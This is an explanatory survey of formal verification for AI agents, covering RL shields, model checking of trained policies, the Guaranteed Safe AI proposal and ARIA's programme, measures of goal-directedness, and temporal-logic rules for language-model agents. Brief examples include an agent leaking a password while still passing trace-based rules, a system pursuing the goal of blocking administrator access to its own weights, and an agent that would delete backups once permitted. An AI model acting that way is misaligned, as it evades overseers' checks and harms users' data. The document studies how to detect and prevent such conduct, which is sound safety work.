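The shield blocks *move* because it can no longer protect the file once the system is in *moving*, even though the file still exists there. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank that must not reach 100 litres. Once opened, the inlet valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in two litres a second, so the shield refuses to open it above 93 litres.

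With its shield, the file agent can only behave like the careful agent, however badly it was trained and whatever its rewards. If there were two backup disks, the shield would allow copying to either, and the agent could learn which was faster. But if the agent could also wait, the shield would not prevent it from waiting forever, because shields enforce only safety properties.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace a forbidden choice. With replacement, the designer must decide what reward the forbidden choice gets. If choosing *delete* in *start* earns the reward for the copy that replaced it, the learner has no reason to stop choosing *delete*. Punishing the choice discourages it, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the guarantee covers the network and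 the shield together, and the network may be unsafe without it.

The calculation doesn't involve the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in two seconds for a simulated car whose network had three hidden layers. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network received only images of the screen, and the shield ensured that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out. The shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine would need reliable instruments for both.

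Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for an environment model the main drawback of the method, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. If the environment visibly violates the model, their construction counts the game as won and the shield permits every action from then on, although a designer would usually prefer the agent to stop.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the modelling for simulated grid worlds. With one call, users can generate a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM without having to write or read it. In one world, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the query `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]` computes the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever touching the lava. The shield applies a threshold to such probabilities because there may be no completely safe action on slippery ground.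 Automatic generation works here because the simulator's code defines the environment exactly, whereas a street or a hospital has no such exact definition.

If one success report in a thousand is wrong, the file agent needs a threshold too, because a shield that required certainty would never permit deletion. A threshold of 1% risk per decision would permit it, but the risk would still add up over many files.

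### Calculating the risk of a fixed policy

A trained policy's risk may be far higher than the lowest that any policy can achieve. To calculate the trained policy's risk, one can fix the policy inside the Markov decision process, so that the network determines the action in each state, or the probability of each action. The result is a Markov chain, which a probabilistic model checker can analyse just as it does for an agent program.

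Suppose a trained file agent usually copies first, but deletes with probability 0.01 in *start* and 0.05 in *failed*. A tenth of copies fail, and the agent always deletes correctly in *copied*. Write L(s) for the probability of eventually losing the file from state s. Then:

- L(failed) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × L(failed)
- L(start) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × L(failed)

The first equation gives L(failed) ≈ 0.055, and the second then gives L(start) ≈ 0.015, a risk of about 1.5% per file. If half of all copies fail, the same policy has a risk of about 5.7%.

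With so few states, a checker can run the network once in each. A network with a hidden state, or one that reads continuous measurements, has too many inputs for that. The checker can instead group the inputs into regions and, for each region, allow every action the network might choose there. This gives an upper limit on the risk. If one region includes inputs that lead to copying and others that lead to deletion, the checker has to assume the worse choice, and the limit may be much higher than the true risk. Hosseini and colleagues cite earlier work by Bacci and Parker (2020) on probabilistic guarantees for policies trained by deep reinforcement learning.

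### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of argument to far more capable systems. A *guaranteed safe* system has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

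The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. "Safety" here includes any requirement that is important enough, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition.

Like Dijkstra, they argue that tests are not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

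They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics are at level 4. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can specify a set of actions they might take, as τ does for a disk, and the verifier then has to account for every action in the set.

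The ranking of specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges (level 1) to a complete account of everything people might want (level 7). Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as those for the water tank, are at level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that general specifications are difficult. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on a great many facts about the world. One could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* is harmful, but that needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network.

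### Are adequate world models and specifications possible?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about initial conditions would be very hard to get. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection about biology, where about 40% of human RNA is still "just unknown", and compares what proofs about biology would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

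Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Even a perfect theory of physics would not determine whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be learned by observation.

One of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, the bound is only 37%. Verifying a long-running agent therefore requires an extremely accurate model and a justification for the value of ε.

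They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only in the weights of a network that nobody can audit. And a plan needs accurate predictions only about the course it follows, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, as Dennis and colleagues did for the rescue robot, but it doesn't show that the assumptions will hold often enough for the guarantee to be worth much.

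Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone is not decisive, because mixed-integer linear programming is just as hard in the worst case and was still used to determine whether the lunar lander's properties held. Defining harm is the more serious obstacle. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance and other narrow tasks, but no one has a comparable specification for a general-purpose assistant.

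### What the backers had changed by 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas and directed by David Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

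*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. One applications team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

Later that year, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. Dalrymple explained in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the training went to the tools themselves, an open-source kit for building models, specifications and proofs. The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. By May 2026,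 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The first application is now cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android phones. Dalrymple, now an adviser to the programme, has moved to a different approach to AI safety. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* describes this as a pivot towards moral realism.

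None of this tests the objections directly, because ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, not after trying and failing to build a model of the world. But it has moved to a field where the objections are weakest, since the rules of a programming language are exact and a proof about a program needs far less guesswork than a proof about a cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. There is good evidence that such software can resist attack. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

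The new projects mostly verify what an AI system produces. If a model writes a firewall and a proof that the firewall is correct, a small trusted program can check the proof without anyone having to understand the model's weights. A valid proof holds whoever wrote the firewall, but it doesn't constrain the model's later behaviour.

Some systems will still contain a network that makes decisions, such as a controller for a power grid. Ammann expects that directly proving stability may be infeasible for these systems, and proposes training a second network to supply a *certificate*. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system approaches a stable state, much as the limit on the careful file agent's remaining actions fell with every step. Finding such a function for a large network may take a lot of computation, but checking a proposed one takes far less, and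 the check doesn't rely on the network that found it.

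## Identifying agents and goals from behaviour (1979 to 2026)

A trained network has no list of beliefs or goals for a checker to read, so a proof about its goals first needs a rule for finding them. The BDI logics take the agent's belief and goal worlds as given, so they don't supply one. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore tried to define beliefs and goals by what a system does.

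In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes "necessary to express what is known about its state". For example, a user may know that a program believes a file is backed up without knowing which bits in its memory hold that information. On this view, even a thermostat can have a few beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold.

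The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system, which *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the system's construction. The *intentional stance* predicts the system by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that the intentional stance predicts it well. A falling stone does not meet this standard, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

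### Comparing two explanations

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing hypotheses. A *device* is a direct rule from past inputs and outputs to the next output. An *agent* is a system that optimises some utility function in its environment, with occasional mistakes. The observer gives both classes equal odds and spreads its belief over the members of each. If M_d is the probability that the class of devices gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that the class of agents gives to them, Bayes' rule yields

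P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is in front of the triangle. There are four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon.

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
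| goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| makes 100 random moves | device | about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip is the stronger evidence of a goal because that balloon is hard to reach. The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. For example, one trajectory heads for a balloon and then turns towards another. The observer strongly favours the agent explanation if agents may change their goals, and otherwise favours the device explanation.

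This method can justify describing a system by its goals in a specification, since it shows when such a description predicts better than a direct rule. But it uses only observed behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the careful file agent from the hasty one until a copy fails. A safety proof is needed for the runs that nobody has observed yet.

### Would the system adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

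Their test uses a causal model in which each variable has a *mechanism* that determines how it depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is its policy. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others except the policy fixed, and checks whether the policy changes.

Suppose the system is a training process that produces file agents. Let D be the command the agent gives (copy or delete), C whether a good copy exists, and R the reward, which depends on C. The test then has four steps:

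1. Swap the effects of the two commands and retrain. If the policy changes, it depends on how D affects C.
2. Reward the agent for having no copy and retrain. If the policy changes, it depends on how C affects R.
3. Repeat step 1 with a reward that no longer depends on C. If the policy still adapts, the system values copies for their own sake. If it stops adapting, copies were only a means to reward.
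4. Repeat step 2 with commands that no longer affect C. The policy should now stop responding, because nothing the agent does makes any difference to its reward.

For an ordinary training process, the test should identify D as a decision, R as the utility it serves, and C as neither.

The agent adapts to the change only if it is retrained. If someone swaps the commands after training, it will issue its usual copy command and destroy the file. Neither the frozen policy nor the hand-written careful program is therefore an agent by this definition, though both are agents in the basic sense of a function from histories to actions. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence. A thermostat would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. People pass the test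 easily because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. A language model with fixed weights might pass in the same way if its prompt described the change.

They prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Neither of these two assumptions holds for most deployed systems. The procedure also merges two agents that share a utility function into one, so it cannot distinguish a person from a robot assistant with exactly the same goals.

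The definition has been more useful for finding mistakes in safety arguments. An earlier proposal was to reward a recommendation system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would change, and the system's policy would change with it. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

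### Scoring a policy against a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this definition does not determine which variables are mechanisms, so the same system can pass or fail depending on how someone models it. They also replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. A policy is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising U predicts its actions.

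The prediction must allow for imperfect agents. For each level of expected utility, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where β = 0 means random choice and β = ∞ means always choosing the best action. The score of a policy π with k available actions is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k)]

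This measures how much better the goal predicts the policy than random guessing does. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Suppose the file agent has tried once to make a copy, has seen whether the attempt worked, and must now delete the original or keep it. One attempt in ten fails. The careful agent deletes only after a success, and the hasty agent always deletes. Their scores are:

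| Utility function | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the original is gone, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 1 if the file survives somewhere, otherwise 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 for *done*, −1 for *lost*, otherwise 0 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The utility function in the first row does not depend on whether the copy worked, so the best prediction it allows is that the careful agent deletes 90% of the time in either case. The average log probability of the agent's actual choices is then 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or −0.325. Random guessing gives −0.693, and the difference is the careful agent's 0.37.

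In the second row, the score does not distinguish protecting a file from destroying it. After a successful copy, the file survives whatever the agent does, so knowing the goal does not help predict its actions. After a failure, the careful agent always saves the file and the hasty agent always destroys it, and both patterns are equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats minimising a utility function like maximising it, and suggest giving it a negative sign for policies that do worse than random.

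The third row shows a more serious problem for a verifier. If only one copy in a thousand fails, both agents score 0.69 to two decimal places, because the score is an average and the hasty agent rarely loses a file. A policy can therefore score highly for a safe goal and still break the safety rule.

When an agent's goal is unknown, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4 × 10 grid where an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the goal grew from one square to three, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The score found by the search stayed between 32 and 35. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal narrower than the real one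 explained its behaviour better. An auditor relying on the search would have identified this narrower goal instead of the one the agent was trained to pursue.

The measure can score a language model on the text it outputs or on its effects in the world. MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from scoring the text, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For effects in the world, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) suggests measuring the goal of blocking administrator access to the model's own weights. If a system pursues a goal that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low.

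A low score can also mean that a system lacks the skill to reach its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate willingness from ability. It estimates a system's capabilities in controlled tasks, calculates the best performance possible with those capabilities, and compares this with the system's actual performance. This would help with language models, whose failures are otherwise hard to interpret. The experiments with the two behavioural measures above used only grid worlds.

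### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Any behaviour is optimal for some utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that a utility function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be said to want 20°. Researchers usually exclude such explanations by preferring simple utility functions or by adding a principle such as maximum entropy, but the behaviour doesn't determine which principle to use.

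The problem remains even if one considers only sensible goals. Suppose a file agent deletes the original at once. Its designer may have valued *done* only slightly above *lost* and penalised each attempt to copy, as in the earlier example. But deleting at once is also optimal for an agent that wants to destroy files, so no number of runs in this environment can distinguish the two. Removing the penalty would distinguish them, provided that both agents can adapt to the change, because the first would then copy before deleting and the second would not. Experiments that change the environment can therefore reveal more than passive observation, though each one excludes only the goals that would have led to a different response.

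Some goals also cannot be detected until an agent has the opportunity to pursue them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure therefore cannot distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about if there is no cheese in the maze. An agent that would delete backups if it had permission likewise scores zero for that goal until it gets permission. A test for such a goal has to give the agent an opportunity to pursue it, preferably in a sandbox.

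Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the observer makes. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. For example, a fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts. They offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already found that the results of their own method depend on the observer's choices. If the model omits the variable that an agent really values, the procedure labels that variable's causes as the agent's utilities instead.

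A model checker needs a fixed list of states and actions anyway, and the theorem it proves is about that list, so frame dependence is less of a problem for verification than it may seem. However, a conveniently chosen frame can hide a violation. Suppose the file agent writes a script that deletes originals overnight. If the script counts as part of the environment, the agent has only written a file, and the rule "the agent never deletes without a copy" still holds, but if the script counts as part of the agent, the agent has broken the rule. A rule about the outcome, such as □¬lost, has the same truth value wherever one draws the boundary.

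Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because it depends on how well a formal model fits a system. They add that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, describing their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about a policy. Such evidence can guide an investigation, but proving that an agent "has no harmful goal" would also require a reason to believe that the set included the right variables.

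### What a capable agent must know

Inferring a goal from behaviour requires a model of the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, work in the other direction. They start with an agent that can pursue many known goals and infer the environment from its choices. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Every state is reachable from every other.
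- The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action.
- The goals are temporal-logic formulas. Each is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, to be reached now, next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve.

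Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For n greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every such probability, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if copying succeeds with probability 0.9, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.045. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can follow longer sequences.

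The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a file agent makes ten attempts to copy, returning to *start* after each, and has to achieve either "more than r attempts succeed" or "at most r attempts succeed". Its actions reveal which one it is pursuing. If each copy succeeds with probability 0.9, the probability of more than eight successes is 0.74, but the probability of more than nine is only 0.35. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 9. An observer who has only the policy, and not the network's weights, can infer from this switch that the probability of a successful copy is between about 0.84 and 0.93. More attempts narrow the range.

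Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound would suggest.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, as most deployed agents do. It also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Where it does apply, the theorem shows that the policy contains information about these probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

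The result has two further gaps that matter for safety. First, it requires every state to be reachable from every other, so it does not cover environments where harm can be irreversible. The file agent's environment fails this condition because no other state can be reached from *lost*. Second, the agent need not have learned about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1 again, the error for an event with probability 0.001 can be nearly 0.005, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Reducing the error to 0.001 would require an agent that can follow sequences of more than 2,200 sub-goals.

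Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models will help with safety proofs that need a model of the world, especially where an agent understands its environment better than its supervisors do. But δ compares the agent with the best possible policy in the real environment, so establishing δ requires knowing how well that policy would do. This usually requires the model that the procedure is supposed to supply.

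*World Models in Pieces* (2026) relaxes the requirement of uniform competence because general agents don't perform equally well at every task. It uses goals that isolate a single transition, and bounds the error for that transition using the agent's performance on those goals over a short horizon. An engineer could then focus on the transitions that a safety argument depends on, such as what happens to a copy after the disk reports success.

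## Writing specifications for language-model agents and checking their plans (2022 to 2026)

An engineer can also specify what an agent must do without first working out its goals. The specification must still apply to a definite program, which is hard to identify for a language-model agent. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that such an agent's "program" consists of prompts, descriptions of the tools the model can call, stored memories, policies and the orchestration code that links them, rather than a single body of source code. The agent may also write part of this program during a run, by changing its instructions or generating new code.

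AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, requires a programmer to have written the agent's plans in a formal language. A language-model agent may instead get a prompt such as "free some disk space, but don't lose anything", which has no formal meaning, and its plans don't exist until the model produces them. Faults can also lie in how an agent's parts fit together. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent is prompted to issue refunds but has no tool for checking whether the customer has returned the item.

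### Turning a run into a trace

Barke and Murali propose recording each run as a trace of *events* and stating rules about the trace. Most existing work records events at the boundary between the model and its tools, such as tool calls and returned results. For the file-deletion agent, a trace might consist of a call to copy, a report that the copy succeeded, and a call to delete. The designer decides which events to record. Two agents that produce the same trace satisfy the same rules, even if they differ in ways the trace does not record.

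A trace is useful when it is hard to find a condition that should hold at every moment. Suppose several sub-agents reorganise a codebase, each in a different order. There may be no condition that the half-finished code always satisfies, but each sub-agent can log its changes, and a rule can restrict the order of the log entries.

However, a rule about a trace cannot cover events that the trace does not record. Suppose the trace records only when the agent reads or sends an email, and the rule is that the agent must answer any email from ABC unless it came from a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule, because the leak is not a recorded event. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding every action that the designer has not explicitly allowed. This works if the leak is a separate action that the system can detect. If the agent puts the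 password in the reply, it performs only permitted actions, so the trace must also record where the contents of a message came from. One of the rules they list forbids the agent to send out any message derived from a confidential source.

One run can also yield several traces. Suppose an agent acquires a file and delegates work on it to a sub-agent, and the rule is that no one may acquire the file twice without a release in between. The logging software could record the parent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes:

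1. parent acquires, parent releases, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases
2. parent acquires, sub-agent acquires, sub-agent releases, parent releases

Trace 1 satisfies the rule and trace 2 violates it, although the agents did the same things. Barke and Murali conclude that designers must define how a run becomes a trace as carefully as they define the rules.

### Permission, order and knowledge

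Many of the rules that Barke and Murali collect from work on agent reliability fit ordinary temporal logic. Write p W q for (p U q) ∨ □p, which means that p holds until q does, if q ever does. Then a rule about order and a rule about permission are:

- (¬retrieve) W authenticate: the agent does not retrieve a customer's order before it has authenticated the customer.
- □(revoke → □¬use): once someone has revoked a permission, the agent never uses it again.

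The permission rule applies even if someone later grants the permission again. A designer who does not want this can replace □¬use with (¬use) W grant.

Barke and Murali also list rules about knowledge and belief, which they found less often in existing work and partly offer as speculation. They state these rules in words. One way to write them, for the file agent and for two agents i and j that share a plan, is:

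- □(delete → S copied): the agent deletes only if the trace so far supports *copied*.
- □(missing → ((¬delete) W verified)): if a check finds the copy missing, the agent does not delete until a later check finds a good copy.
- □(start → (Kᵢ plan ∧ Kⱼ plan ∧ KᵢKⱼ plan ∧ KⱼKᵢ plan)): the agents start only if each knows the plan and each knows that the other knows it.

S p is true at a point if p follows from the events recorded so far under inference rules the designer has written. One rule might be that a success report from the copy command supports *copied*. S describes what the evidence supports rather than what the agent believes. It is only as reliable as the inference rules, and a success report can be wrong.

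The rule about missing copies is necessary because a success report stays in the trace permanently. If the designer's inference rules don't withdraw *copied* after contrary evidence, the old report still supports it, and an agent that reaches an early conclusion and ignores what it learns later would pass the check.

The rule about shared plans is meant to prevent failed handovers. Suppose agent i copies files, agent j deletes the originals, and i sends j the plan. Once j receives the message, it knows the plan and knows that i, which wrote the plan, knows it too. But i doesn't know that the message arrived until j acknowledges it. A checker can therefore enforce the rule by confirming that the receipt and the acknowledgement both occur before *start*. This is knowledge in the sense of interpreted systems, so a language model with the plan in its context may still not follow it.

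Other rules cannot be checked on a single trace. To show that an agent's output does not depend on text from an untrusted web page, one has to compare runs that differ only in that text. Barke and Murali suggest logics such as HyperLTL, whose formulas refer to several runs at once.

Some rules also contain words that no program can evaluate exactly. A cooking agent should not serve rotten food, and a driving agent should take extra care at a busy intersection, but what counts as busy differs between rush hour and two in the morning. A language model can judge such conditions using few resources, but its mistakes carry over into the verdict. Barke and Murali know of no general framework for reasoning with such judgements.

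### A systematic review of the evidence

Most people who know what an agent should not do cannot write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate their requirements into it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews this work along with research on verification and enforcement. It follows PRISMA 2020, a set of guidelines for systematic reviews. In late May 2026 the reviewers searched six databases for studies published since 2022 on the plans of language-model agents. They found 89 records, of which 18 were duplicates. One reviewer screened the remaining 71, rejected 24 on title and abstract and nine after reading the full text, and kept 38.

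In September three of the reviewers tested the screening by repeating the search, which returned only 37 records. The screening was fairly consistent, as they agreed on 32 of these, giving a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the original search was far from complete, since they unanimously accepted ten earlier studies that it had missed. They also unanimously rejected three studies that the review includes, which translate English into temporal logic in general and involve no agent.

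The reviewers then rated the certainty of nine main claims using GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. They rated two claims "Moderate": that no agent in a large test scored above 60% for safety, and that models write syntactically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time. They gave the other seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. These ratings are generous, because the reviewers started each claim at "High", whereas GRADE normally starts observational evidence at "Low".

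The review's main evidence that specification is the bottleneck is the claim that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language are semantically correct. This is one of the claims rated "Very Low".

### How often translation succeeds

The planning language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A conventional planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

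*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave models a domain file and an English description of a task and had them write the problem file. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. So for about 70% of the descriptions, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong task. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on translating descriptions into problem files.

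The range therefore describes two models from 2024 on one benchmark and is not a general rate for language models. Part of the shortfall also arose because the models often gave objects types that the domain file did not use, which had little to do with understanding the task. Scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types.

Newer models do much better on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that employees of their company wrote for video game testing and standard planning problems. The models received the domain file and the list of objects and had to write only the goal. Half the goals could not be expressed with the material supplied, and the right answer for those was to say so. The models were correct 92% to 96% of the time, and Gemini 2.5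 Flash did best.

Each model also wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that had none. These are among the worst errors for a safety case, because the planner receives a well-formed goal and gives no warning. Refusing to translate a goal that could have been expressed is also an error, but the user can see it.

Results for temporal logic show a similar gap between form and meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that NL2Spec, a tool from 2023, translated 44.4% of requirements correctly by itself and 86.11% when a person could help resolve ambiguities. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, tested several general-purpose models on sentences from textbooks, research papers and hand-made examples. The models handled the formulas' syntax better than the formulas' meaning. Detailed prompts helped, and presenting the task as a Python program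 to complete helped substantially.

The models also handled future-time operators better than past-time operators. This matters for safety because many rules refer to the past, such as "delete only if a copy has succeeded". Future-time operators can usually express such a rule, as in the file agent's "until" formula, but the result is further from the English sentence.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

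Suppose the user wants the file agent to delete the original only when a good copy exists. The correct formula is

□(delete → copied)

and a model instead writes

□delete → copied

Without the brackets, □ applies only to *delete*. The formula now means that if the agent deletes at every point of the run, a copy exists at the start. No run of the file agent consists entirely of deletions, so every run satisfies the formula. A model checker will correctly report that the careful agent, the hasty agent and an agent that deletes the original at once all satisfy it. Giving an operator the wrong scope is a common mistake, and it was the main source of error when Danso and colleagues had models translate 56 security requirements.

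The checker has correctly proved that every run satisfies the translation ψ, but the user needed to know that every run satisfies the intended rule φ. The proof gives false assurance if ψ allows some run that φ forbids. If ψ is stricter than φ, an agent that satisfies φ may fail the check, but an agent that passes is still safe. A safety claim therefore requires only that ψ implies φ, not that the two formulas are equivalent.

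### Detecting a mistranslation

If someone has already written a correct specification, a program can compare the model's version with it. Zuo and colleagues turn each problem file into a graph of objects and facts, add any facts that the goal implies but does not state, and test whether the graphs have the same structure. They prove that the test succeeds exactly when the files describe the same planning problem. The test takes 12 milliseconds on average. Danso and colleagues use the model checker NuSMV to test whether two temporal formulas are equivalent or whether one implies the other. Both formulas must use the same basic propositions, so the researchers supply these in the prompt. A language model that chooses its own names may use both `copied` and `backup_ok`, and the checker cannot determine whether they mean the same thing.

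These comparisons are useful for measuring models, but they require a correct formula, and a user who already had one would not need a translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the problem as circular because a new domain has no independent correct specification to check against.

One of its proposals is to obtain two translations and have a model checker look for a run that satisfies only one. For the two formulas above, a shortest such run is start, delete, lost. The user can say that this run is unacceptable without reading temporal logic, and the answer shows which formula is wrong. The method fails if both translations contain the same mistake, because then no run satisfies only one of them. The reviewers found no study of the complete procedure, in which each run that distinguishes the translations goes back to the language model for another attempt.

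It takes less work to test the formula on a few runs that the user has already labelled good or bad. The run in which the agent immediately deletes the original would reveal the missing brackets. Such tests can reveal errors but cannot show that a formula is right.

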